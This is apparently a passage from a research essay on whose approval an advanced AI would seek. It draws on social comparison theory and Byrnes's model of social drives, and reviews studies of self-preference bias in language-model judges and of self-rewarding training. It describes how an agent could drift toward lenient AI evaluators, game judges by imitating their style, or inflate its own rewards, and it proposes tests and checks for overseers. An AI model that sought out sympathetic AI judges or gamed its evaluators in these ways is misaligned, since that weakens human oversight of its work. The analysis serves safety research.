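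For an AGI, these attributes would include computing power, training data and the time it had for the task. If it reads every relevant case in a minute and then writes a better legal brief than a human lawyer, its brief may be better mostly because it reads faster. Comparing its brief with one by another AI that had read the same cases would reveal more about the quality of its argument.

A copy would match the AGI in all these attributes, but it would also have the same legal ability, so any difference between their briefs would be due to chance. The AGI would learn more from an AI with similar resources but different training. The need for precision therefore gives the AGI a reason to compare itself with other AIs rather than humans, but not to prefer copies of itself.

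Similar people are also less useful for checking facts. Goethals and Darley thought that agreement from someone different can be more convincing, because it is less likely to come from a shared bias. Suppose that an AGI has an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If it finds that an equally reliable human who makes unrelated mistakes agrees, the chance that they are right rises to 94%. If a copy with the same blind spots agrees, the chance stays at 80%. An AGI that wanted to be right would therefore have good reason to consult people even after it had overtaken them, as long as they were still reasonably reliable.

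The precision of a comparison would influence whose approval an AGI wanted only if the AGI assumed that whoever performs at its level is also the best judge of its work. That assumption is often reasonable, since people who can do something well usually notice mistakes that others miss. But it isn't always true. A sprinter, for example, may value the opinion of a coach who can't run.

### Looking up

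Gerber, Wheeler and Suls (2018), in *A Social Comparison Theory Meta-Analysis 60+ Years On*, combined decades of experiments on whom people choose to compare themselves with. When people could choose between someone better off and someone worse off, they strongly preferred the better-off person if nothing had threatened their view of themselves. They found no evidence that people mainly chose the worse-off person even after such a threat. When people could also choose someone at their own level, their preferences were less distinct.

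This supports Festinger only in part. An experiment that lets people compare themselves only with someone better or someone worse can't show that they prefer an equal. Festinger also expected people to compare somewhat upward when judging their abilities, because they want to improve, and someone slightly better than them is both similar and superior.

The results are harder to reconcile with self-enhancement. Gerber and colleagues found that people usually judge themselves less favourably after comparing themselves with someone better. When experimenters varied how well participants did relative to others, participants' judgements of their own ability changed by about 0.65 to 0.75 standard deviations. Prompting people to think about similarities had, at most, a very weak opposite effect, making them see themselves as more like the other person. People therefore tend to choose comparisons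 that make them feel worse about themselves, and researchers have not settled why. Threats may strengthen this habit, according to a summary of the research in *Social comparison threat and coping*.

An AGI that wanted to feel superior would have reason to keep comparing itself with humans, because it would usually win. An AGI that compared itself with better performers, as people do, would choose whoever was best at each task. It might start with human experts and switch to other AIs as those overtook them, without preferring AIs as such. Researchers could test whether it was looking for ability or similarity by offering it a stronger human and a weaker AI, and choosing the human would point to ability.

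### Shared identity and shared surroundings

People also compare themselves with members of their own group. *Evaluating a sex-related ability* (1975) describes an experiment on whether people prefer to compare themselves with similar others or with those who set the standard. Men and women took a test on which, the researchers told them, one sex did better. Most wanted to see scores from their own sex first, even if the other sex supposedly set the standard. They may still have wanted a precise comparison, because they believed that sex affected the scores.

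Experiments on group favouritism show the effect of identity more clearly. In work published in 1971, Henri Tajfel and colleagues divided schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they supposedly preferred. The boys gave more money to members of their own group, though they didn't know who those members were and gained nothing themselves. But they already had years of experience with school classes and sports teams, so we can't infer from their behaviour whether a label like "AI" would have the same effect on a mind that had never belonged to a group.

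People also compare themselves with whoever is around them. They may compare themselves with a colleague at the next desk, even if that colleague isn't especially similar in ability or background. *Agency and Communion in Social Comparison* (Locke, 2020) describes how social motives and comparisons shape each other, and how the social context affects the way people express both.

Surroundings would carry over to an AGI more easily than the other influences. Suppose that 95% of its exchanges are with other AIs and 5% are with people. For people to have as much influence overall as the AIs, each person's reaction would need 19 times the weight of an AI's. The AIs could have more influence even if the AGI recognised no kinship with them, and its overseers could change the balance by changing whom it worked with.

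A sense of kinship based on shared childhood, status or group rivalry would need more explanation in an AGI. Children spend years among others of the same age, compete with them for attention and prizes, and learn which groups look down on theirs. An AGI that learned alone would have no classmates or rivals. A learning algorithm would not by itself make the AGI resent humans as a group or feel loyal to machines.

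Developers could unintentionally give AIs such a social life. They might train many AIs together, rank them against one another and keep only the best, which would give each AI rivals of its own kind. Or they might have teams of AIs compete for resources that humans control, and the AIs might learn to treat humans as a separate group with opposing interests. Festinger suggested that people with similar abilities and opinions tend to group together, which divides society into segments. AIs that at first compared themselves only for precision could separate from humans in the same way, and then develop the group identity they had lacked.

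### Detectors for faces, voices and gaits

A brain-like AGI might treat humans as social beings even if it had little in common with them. In Byrnes's account, human social drives rely on innate detectors that respond to signs of another person, such as a face, a way of walking, speech or a soft touch. Byrnes thinks there is good evidence that the brainstem has an innate face detector, and strongly suspects that it also has a speech detector, which would help children learn language.

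These detectors respond to a few signs that, during human evolution, usually meant another human was nearby. They don't measure how similar someone is to oneself, but whoever triggers a person's detectors tends to resemble that person, because both are usually human. An AGI with the same detectors would respond to human faces and voices, even though it resembled other AIs far more closely.

The detectors leave much of what people care about undecided. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* says that the detectors reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria, but that people disagree about flies. Someone who sees bees as uninteresting automatons may start caring about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do.

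Culture may change what people respond to even when their detectors stay the same. Byrnes speculates that adults in the ancient Near East once reacted to realistic images as if they were alive, and that this changed gradually from around 1300 to 800 BC. This would help explain why people in Mesopotamia fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other idols. If Byrnes is right, later experience could widen or narrow the range of beings an AGI cared about, even if it had good detectors.

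Byrnes thinks designers could build the detectors with ordinary machine learning, and is sure that adequate detectors for human speech already exist. The detectors in humans also seem to respond to appealing animals, but Byrnes is inclined to tune an AGI's to people alone. Animals could then do well to the extent that people want them to, which people mostly do when it requires no sacrifice from them. Byrnes would also make paying attention to people rewarding for the AGI, as it seems to be for humans.

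Other AIs could trigger these detectors by accident, since many already speak in realistic human voices. Suppose that 95% of the voices an AGI hears are synthetic, and that its detector accepts 99% of human voices and 1% of synthetic ones. About 16% of the voices it accepts as human would then come from AIs. If the detector accepted 10% of synthetic voices, the share would be about two-thirds, so most of the approval the AGI took to be human could come from AIs, even though its designers had tuned it to people.

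Text would cause the opposite problem, because a typed message has no face or voice. People can feel a friend's approval in a letter because they have learned to connect the words with someone they know. An AGI that communicated with its overseers only in writing might never learn this connection, or might learn it equally for any AI that wrote in the same style. Designers would have to give it reliable information about who wrote each message, not just signs that the writer seemed human.

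The AGI would also need to recognise what others feel. Byrnes considers giving it human-like emotions, which it could use to understand people's emotions. Alternatively, it could learn about human emotions by watching people, and programmers would then find and label the relevant concepts inside it. Byrnes leans towards the second option but has reservations about how those concepts would change over time.

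The choice could affect whom the AGI found easiest to understand. If it used its own emotions as a guide, it might read AIs with the same emotions more accurately than it read people. If its concepts came from watching humans, it might understand people well and respond to an AI only when that AI expressed itself in a human way. This suggests that learning from humans would do more to keep people at the centre of the AGI's social world, though Byrnes doesn't draw this conclusion.

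### Instincts that evolved among AGIs

Developers could evolve an AGI's social drives instead of writing them, by simulating many AGIs living together and keeping the reward functions that work best. In an earlier online discussion, Byrnes said that AGIs would presumably evolve some kind of social instincts if they were similarly powerful and could gain from cooperating. They would also need rough ways of recognising one another, much as humans have face detectors.

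If the developers then used the same reward function to train an AGI among humans, it might treat people as fellow members of its group, as outsiders, or as things to which its social instincts didn't apply. Byrnes said he had no idea which it would be, and thought it impossible to say in advance. In the third case, the AGI would have no interest in people's approval.

Byrnes's opponent in the discussion found this too pessimistic, arguing that the simulations would probably contain realistic humans and that it would be odd if an AGI that had developed alongside them failed to recognise real humans as thinking beings. People readily see minds in animals and even in inanimate objects, and the opponent saw no reason why an AGI would be worse at this. The opponent also doubted that innate detectors would matter much for a powerful learner.

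That reply may well be right about recognition, but it's possible to recognise a mind without caring what it thinks. Byrnes pointed out that people's social instincts sometimes extend to animals and sometimes don't, as on factory farms. A farmer can know that a pig feels fear without being moved by it. An AGI might likewise predict human opinions accurately without finding human approval rewarding.

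Hyman concluded that researchers have to find out people's reference groups instead of assuming them, and the same approach makes sense for an AGI with evolved instincts. Developers could put the AGI among humans and unfamiliar AIs in a simulation and observe whose reactions changed its behaviour when those reactions had no other consequences. They would have to repeat the test as the AGI learned more, since what it counted as a fellow creature could change, as it does in people who come to care about bees.

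### Admiring those who share what excites us

People can also come to admire someone because of an interest they share. This is Byrnes's "desire-first" route, which Bob the wine connoisseur followed. Byrnes also gives the example of someone who is proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses. They may have learned it because the cool older children at school were fans (the person-first route) or because they loved the films (the desire-first route).

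In one version of the mechanism, Bob's excitement about wine blends into admiration for anyone he sees talking eagerly about it, whether an acquaintance, a celebrity or a fictional character. Byrnes suggests the excitement adds to the bodily arousal that, in the model, determines how much someone's approval matters.

A second version relies on the cross-talk between thoughts that may lead the eight-year-old gamer to feel that everyone shares his delight. Byrnes is unsure about the details of both versions and whether either would work in an AGI without human-like emotions.

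Excitement about a subject may not turn into lasting admiration for a person. Byrnes once proposed a similar transfer in the other direction, in *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an essay he now mostly disowns. If Beth likes Alice and Alice skateboards, he thought, then skateboarding should start to appeal to Beth. He withdrew this idea in 2025 because Beth's brain would eventually learn to distinguish the thought of Alice skateboarding, which is rewarding, from the thought of skateboarding herself, which isn't.

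The same reasoning suggests that Bob would gradually stop admiring people who only mention wine, but keep admiring those who teach him something or pour him a good glass. If so, an AGI that enjoyed resolving confusion would admire whoever kept resolving its confusion, not everyone who shared its curiosity.

Byrnes doesn't work through the case of an AGI whose interests few humans share, but we can use the model to estimate what might happen. Suppose the AGI is fascinated by a branch of mathematics that its human overseer finds dull and another AI works on all day. In the earlier formula, the reward is the friend setting times arousal times the inferred feeling. Assume the friend setting is 1 for both the overseer and the other AI, and that a shared interest adds 0.6 to arousal, up to a maximum of 1.

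The overseer could retrain the AGI, so it has an arousal of 0.5. It is quite pleased with the AGI's work (0.8), which gives a reward of 0.40. The other AI has little power over the AGI, so its arousal starts at 0.1, but their shared interest raises this to 0.7. If the other AI is moderately pleased (0.5), the reward is 0.35, slightly less than the reward from the overseer. If the AGI came to depend less on the overseer and the overseer's arousal fell to 0.4, the reward from the overseer would drop to 0.32. The other AI's approval would then be worth more, even though the other AI was harder to please.

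This would be drift towards a self-similar evaluator, but the AGI would be responding to a shared interest rather than to the evaluator being an AI. A human who loved the same mathematics would have an arousal of 1 and, if as pleased as the overseer, would give a reward of 0.80, twice as much as anyone else. But there might be few such people, and they would need to sleep. They might also stop being able to tell the AGI anything new about the subject, whereas other AIs could keep up with the AGI.

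Detectors tuned to people might prevent this drift, since an AI that didn't trigger them would provide no Approval Reward. But Byrnes's example of admiring a fictional character suggests that admiration, at least in humans, can extend beyond living people. An AGI might learn to respond to an AI that it talked with every day and found exciting, unless its designers kept checking whom it responded to.

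People with rare interests still care about people who don't share those interests. A mathematician may want colleagues to admire a proof and also want a spouse, who can't follow it, to find them kind. The desire-first route can add to the people whose approval someone wants without removing anyone. Byrnes regards the desire-first and person-first routes as two ends of a spectrum, so an AGI could value AI opinions of its mathematics and human opinions of its conduct. How well that worked would depend partly on how much of the AGI's time and attention went to mathematics.

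Designers would have some control over this by choosing what the AGI enjoys. A general dislike of confusion would give it something in common with scientists, detectives and inquisitive children, but a passion for one technical problem could leave it with almost no human peers. If it found people fascinating, as Byrnes's proposed reward for attending to them might encourage, ordinary people would always have something to tell it, at least about their own lives. However, other AIs might still explain human behaviour to it better than humans could.

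Even the interests that designers choose for an AGI may reflect a preference for similar minds. Byrnes wants an AGI with his own truth-seeking temperament and wonders whether this is narcissism, but he attributes it more to the comfort of familiarity. He also has practical reasons, such as using human experience to foresee what might go wrong. An AGI like this would probably find peers among people who enjoy long technical arguments. It might have less regard for people who don't, although it would be supposed to help them too.

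## Language models that rate their own kind of output more highly

Developers already use language models to rank chatbots, grade other models' answers and supply rewards in training, because people couldn't read that much text. These judges often give their own answers high scores, which may be bias or may just mean that the answers are good. The bias, called self-preference, is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. An AGI whose work resembled an AI judge's could benefit from this bias, and would then have a reason to prefer AI evaluators even if it felt no kinship with them.

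### Early studies

In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of chatbots' answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that GPT-4 agreed with people 80% to 85% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Zheng and colleagues also described several biases in such judges, including a bias toward long answers and a bias toward the judge's own answers.

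A year later, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then compared pairs of summaries without being told who wrote them. The models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over those written by people. Human raters also liked GPT-4's summaries best, but only by a modest margin, choosing them over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries by a larger margin than the human raters did.

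GPT-4 also picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. When the researchers labelled the summaries with the wrong authors, both GPT models switched their preference to the one labelled as their own, but only for one of the two sets of articles.

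These judgments were unreliable, since swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time. The training also made models more confident in all their comparisons, which could explain part of the link between recognition and preference.

### Choosing between human and AI writing

An AGI might benefit from AI judges that favour AI writing in general, whether or not they especially favour their own. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Human research assistants made the same choices for text by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

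| Item | Model that wrote the AI text | Models choosing the AI text | People choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The difference between models and people was largest for products, where most people preferred the human description. But only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. The film summaries may have differed in content as well as style, because the models wrote theirs from only a title and a year.

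Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to test whether each model particularly favoured its own writing. Some models write more appealing text than others, and some choose AI text more often. After accounting for both, the models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. The data would very probably have revealed a difference of five points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin has a stake in the question because he or she runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public data.

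In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied models that screen résumés. According to an early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), the bias against human-written résumés was 68% to 88%, and models preferred their own résumés to those by other models even when the content was equally good. The researchers have since revised the paper, so the figures may have changed.

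On Laurito and colleagues' evidence, an AGI wouldn't need a copy of itself to find a sympathetic judge, because most language models might do.

### How much of the preference is bias

Bias is easier to tell from good judgment in mathematics, programming and factual questions, because researchers can check which answer is right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others. The most accurate models chose their own answers most often and were usually right to. On maths problems where only one of the two solutions was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own solution was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

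A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, so that last figure may not be entirely due to favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge still voted for the wrong answer, it couldn't be favouring itself. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B's average probability of voting for a wrong answer was 62% when the answer was its own and about 43% when it was another model's, so only about 19 percentage points came from self-preference.

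Across all 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this check. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiment, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. GPT-4 was 18 percentage points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' on one set of articles, and 23 points less likely on the other. The best-known early evidence of self-preference may therefore have been mostly poor judging.

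Some models, including several of the larger ones, seem to favour their own answers. On the general-knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B was 23 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for others'. Yang and colleagues compared 20 models using pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. More capable models were not reliably less biased. According to Żatuchin's summary, eight of the 20 favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models'.

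Newer models favoured their own answers much more consistently when judging medical answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

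Ansari and colleagues compared rankings of the same answer, so a model would not appear biased just because it wrote better answers. Part of the gap arises because the other judges also rank their own answers higher, which pushes everyone else's down. If all eight models did this equally, each would move its own answer up by about 1.07 positions (1.22 × 7/8), which is still a substantial bias.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no overall self-preference when models judged selections of story ingredients rather than writing. Ten models were each given the same 200 one-sentence ingredients, such as events and characters, and picked the 20 that would make the best story. The models then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, but most of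 the other judges also liked them. The researchers therefore accounted for how good the selections were and how strict each judge was when testing for self-preference. They excluded two models whose scores varied too little, with at least 81% falling on two neighbouring points of the scale, but they also found no significant self-preference when they included them.

The difference between these two studies suggests that much of the bias depends on how an answer is written. It might also depend on each model's criteria for a good medical answer. A doctor who believes every answer should list side effects will list them and mark down answers that leave them out. That doctor would rank their own answers higher than colleagues would, even without recognising them or caring who wrote them.

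### Recognition or familiarity

Researchers often suggest that judges favour text that seems familiar, which they measure by its perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of each word)

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, based on the probability the model gives each word as it reads. A perplexity of 4 means the model typically gave each next word a one-in-four chance, and a lower number means the text was easier to predict. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. In 2024, Koki Wataoka and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text, no matter who had written it.

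If familiarity were the whole explanation, judges would treat their own text like any other equally predictable text. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour their own output. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 for code and 1.03 for health advice. Familiarity could therefore explain nearly all of the bias in health advice, but not in code.

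Recognition was more strongly linked to self-preference in code, where the ratio rose to 1.88 when judges correctly identified an output as their own. This doesn't prove that recognition caused the preference, because a judge may be more likely to identify an answer as its own if it rates the answer highly.

Judges can also favour text they didn't write. Żatuchin reports that in Awuni, Achenie and colleagues' *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges never scored their own output but still gave models from their own family a boost of 3.4 to 8.4 points. Żatuchin also reports that the method in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which rewrites both answers in the same style, reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Both results are consistent with judges preferring familiar text, though rewriting would also make an author harder to recognise.

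Telling a judge who produced a piece of work affects its scores, separately from who actually produced it. Chae and colleagues showed models the same selections again, sometimes labelled as the judge's own and sometimes as another language model's. The label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the other label, and it made no difference whether the label was true. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as someone else's. In a further test with research proposals, the "own" label slightly raised overall scores but lowered feasibility scores.

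When Ansari and colleagues told judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 positions. A judge may not recognize its product name as its own, or its training may have biased it for or against the named models.

An AGI's overseers could hide who wrote each output, which should remove the effect of labels. A judge's preference for familiar writing is harder to remove, because it would favour any AI that wrote like the judge. An AGI could also adopt the judge's style.

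### Whose feedback models follow

Language models seem to favour advice from people over advice from other language models. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models questions on reading comprehension, reasoning and morality, along with answers supposedly from friends, human experts or other language models. The models were more likely to adopt answers attributed to experts, even when those answers were wrong. When one human expert and one language model disagreed, the models changed their own answers toward the expert's more readily. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a similar order when models judged work by its label, with experts first, then people in general, language models and unknown authors.

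This is compatible with Laurito and colleagues' results. Models may prefer AI writing when they don't know who wrote it and still defer to an expert when told that one is speaking. They could have learned this deference from human text, in which people often defer to experts.

An AGI would not necessarily keep this habit just because current models have it. The models had little information beyond the label, whereas an AGI would learn from experience who was usually right. *Human aversion?* (2025) describes a more realistic design, in which a model combines predictions from human and machine advisers after seeing how accurate each one was in the previous round. If the human and machine advisers had identical records, any difference in how much the model relied on them would reflect a preference for one type of source.

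Following advice is also different from wanting approval. A model may copy an expert's answer because the answer is probably correct, just as someone may trust a tax adviser without caring whether the adviser likes them. To learn whose approval a model wants, researchers would have to let the model choose its judge.

### Two equally strict judges

An agent that wants only approval can still drift toward judges like itself. Suppose two judges each approve half the work they see. The neutral judge ignores style. The partial judge approves 60% of work that resembles its own and 40% of the rest, and sees equal amounts of both. An agent whose work resembles the partial judge's gets 60% approval from that judge and 50% from the neutral one.

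Under the softmax rule from the report-writing example, the agent would go from choosing the partial judge half the time to choosing it 90% of the time in about 130 updates. The agent drifts toward this judge because the judge is lenient, not because it feels any kinship with it. The judge is lenient toward the agent because their work is similar. Like the models that learned to target gameable users, the agent needs only a cue that predicts approval, and whether a reviewer is an AI could be such a cue.

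The difference between AI and human judges could be much larger. In Laurito and colleagues' study, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 53 percentage points more often than people did. An agent rewarded whenever its description beat a human's would have about the same incentive to seek out AI judges as the report writer did to seek out the lenient reviewer, whose approval rate was 50 points higher.

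Overseers who compared only the judges' overall approval rates would miss the problem, since both judges approve 50%. Subtracting each judge's overall average from its verdicts wouldn't help either, because it would lower both judges' rewards by 0.5 and leave the partial judge's 0.1 higher. To remove that gap, overseers would have to calculate each judge's average from its verdicts on work like the agent's own.

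Assigning judges at random would stop the agent from choosing them, but a judge that favors writing like its own would still reward the agent for writing more like it. An agent that started with a mixture of styles could come to resemble AI judges this way, and if it later got to choose its judges, it would have more reason to choose AI ones.

To test whether an agent seeks approval or similar judges, researchers could offer it a strict judge that resembles it and a lenient one that doesn't. If the similar judge approves 40% of the agent's work and the dissimilar judge approves 60%, an agent that wants only approval should choose the dissimilar judge once it has learned these rates. An agent that keeps choosing the similar judge is giving up 20 percentage points of approval for something else.

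Researchers could then adjust the similar judge's strictness until the agent chose each judge equally often. If that happened when the similar judge approved 45% of the time and the dissimilar one 60%, similarity would be making up for an approval rate 15 percentage points lower. A gap near zero would mean that the agent's choices depended only on how often each judge approved.

The similar judge might also attract the agent by replying faster or giving more useful comments, so both judges should give verdicts at the same speed and without comments. To test whether the label alone matters, researchers could swap the names of the AI and the human while keeping their verdicts the same. An agent whose AI judges had always been lenient might keep choosing AI judges out of habit, so researchers should train some agents with lenient AI judges and strict human ones, and others with the reverse,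 then give both groups time to learn the new approval rates.

In Byrnes's model, an AI might keep preferring the strict similar judge because they share an interest, which makes the judge's approval matter more to the AI, and not necessarily out of loyalty to other AIs. Researchers could test this by adding a human judge with the same interest, who should be just as attractive to the AI if the explanation is right.

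### Models that reward themselves

In self-rewarding training, a model is its own evaluator, the most similar one it could have. It writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and learns to write more like the best and less like the worst. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model improved at both following instructions and judging answers over three rounds of this training. The paper describes its results as preliminary. Some of its tests used GPT-4 as a judge, so a preference for AI writing might have added to the measured improvement.

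A model that started rating all its answers more highly wouldn't necessarily learn anything different. If it added a point to every score, the ranking of its answers would stay the same. But if it overrated one kind of answer, such as confident ones, each round of training would lead it to produce more of them.

General score inflation would become a problem once most scores reached the top of the scale, because tied answers leave the model nothing to learn from. This doesn't seem to have happened within three rounds in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), which repeated the self-rewarding method with Mistral 7B. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,000 prompts in every round, which produced 3,696 usable pairs of best and worst answers in the first round, 3,588 in the second and 3,646 in the third. If more and more answers had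 been getting top marks, the number of pairs should have fallen steadily. The average score could still have risen without reaching the top.

In another version of the method, scores rise almost automatically. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model itself gives it, so the model is rewarded for answers it was already likely to give. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% chance and the only other answer 40%. In a simple version of this training, each round squares both probabilities and rescales them to total 100%. The probability of the likelier answer rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, and the average reward rises from −0.67 to −0.16.

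If the favourite is correct, the model has become more accurate, but if it is wrong, the chance of a correct answer has fallen from 40% to 4%. The reward has risen by the same amount in either case. This kind of self-rewarding can therefore help a model that is usually right become more consistent, but it can't identify the model's errors.

Meta-rewarding training adds a step in which the model judges its own judgments and learns to judge more like the ones it rates highest. This could correct careless judging. But if the model even slightly favored generous judgments, its standards could become more lenient with each round, although the same model remained the judge.

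Developers could check for this by keeping a copy of the original judge and having it score the answers from every round. If the current judge's scores rise much faster than the copy's, the current judge has probably become more lenient. The copy would share any bias the model had at the start, so people would still need to check some answers themselves.
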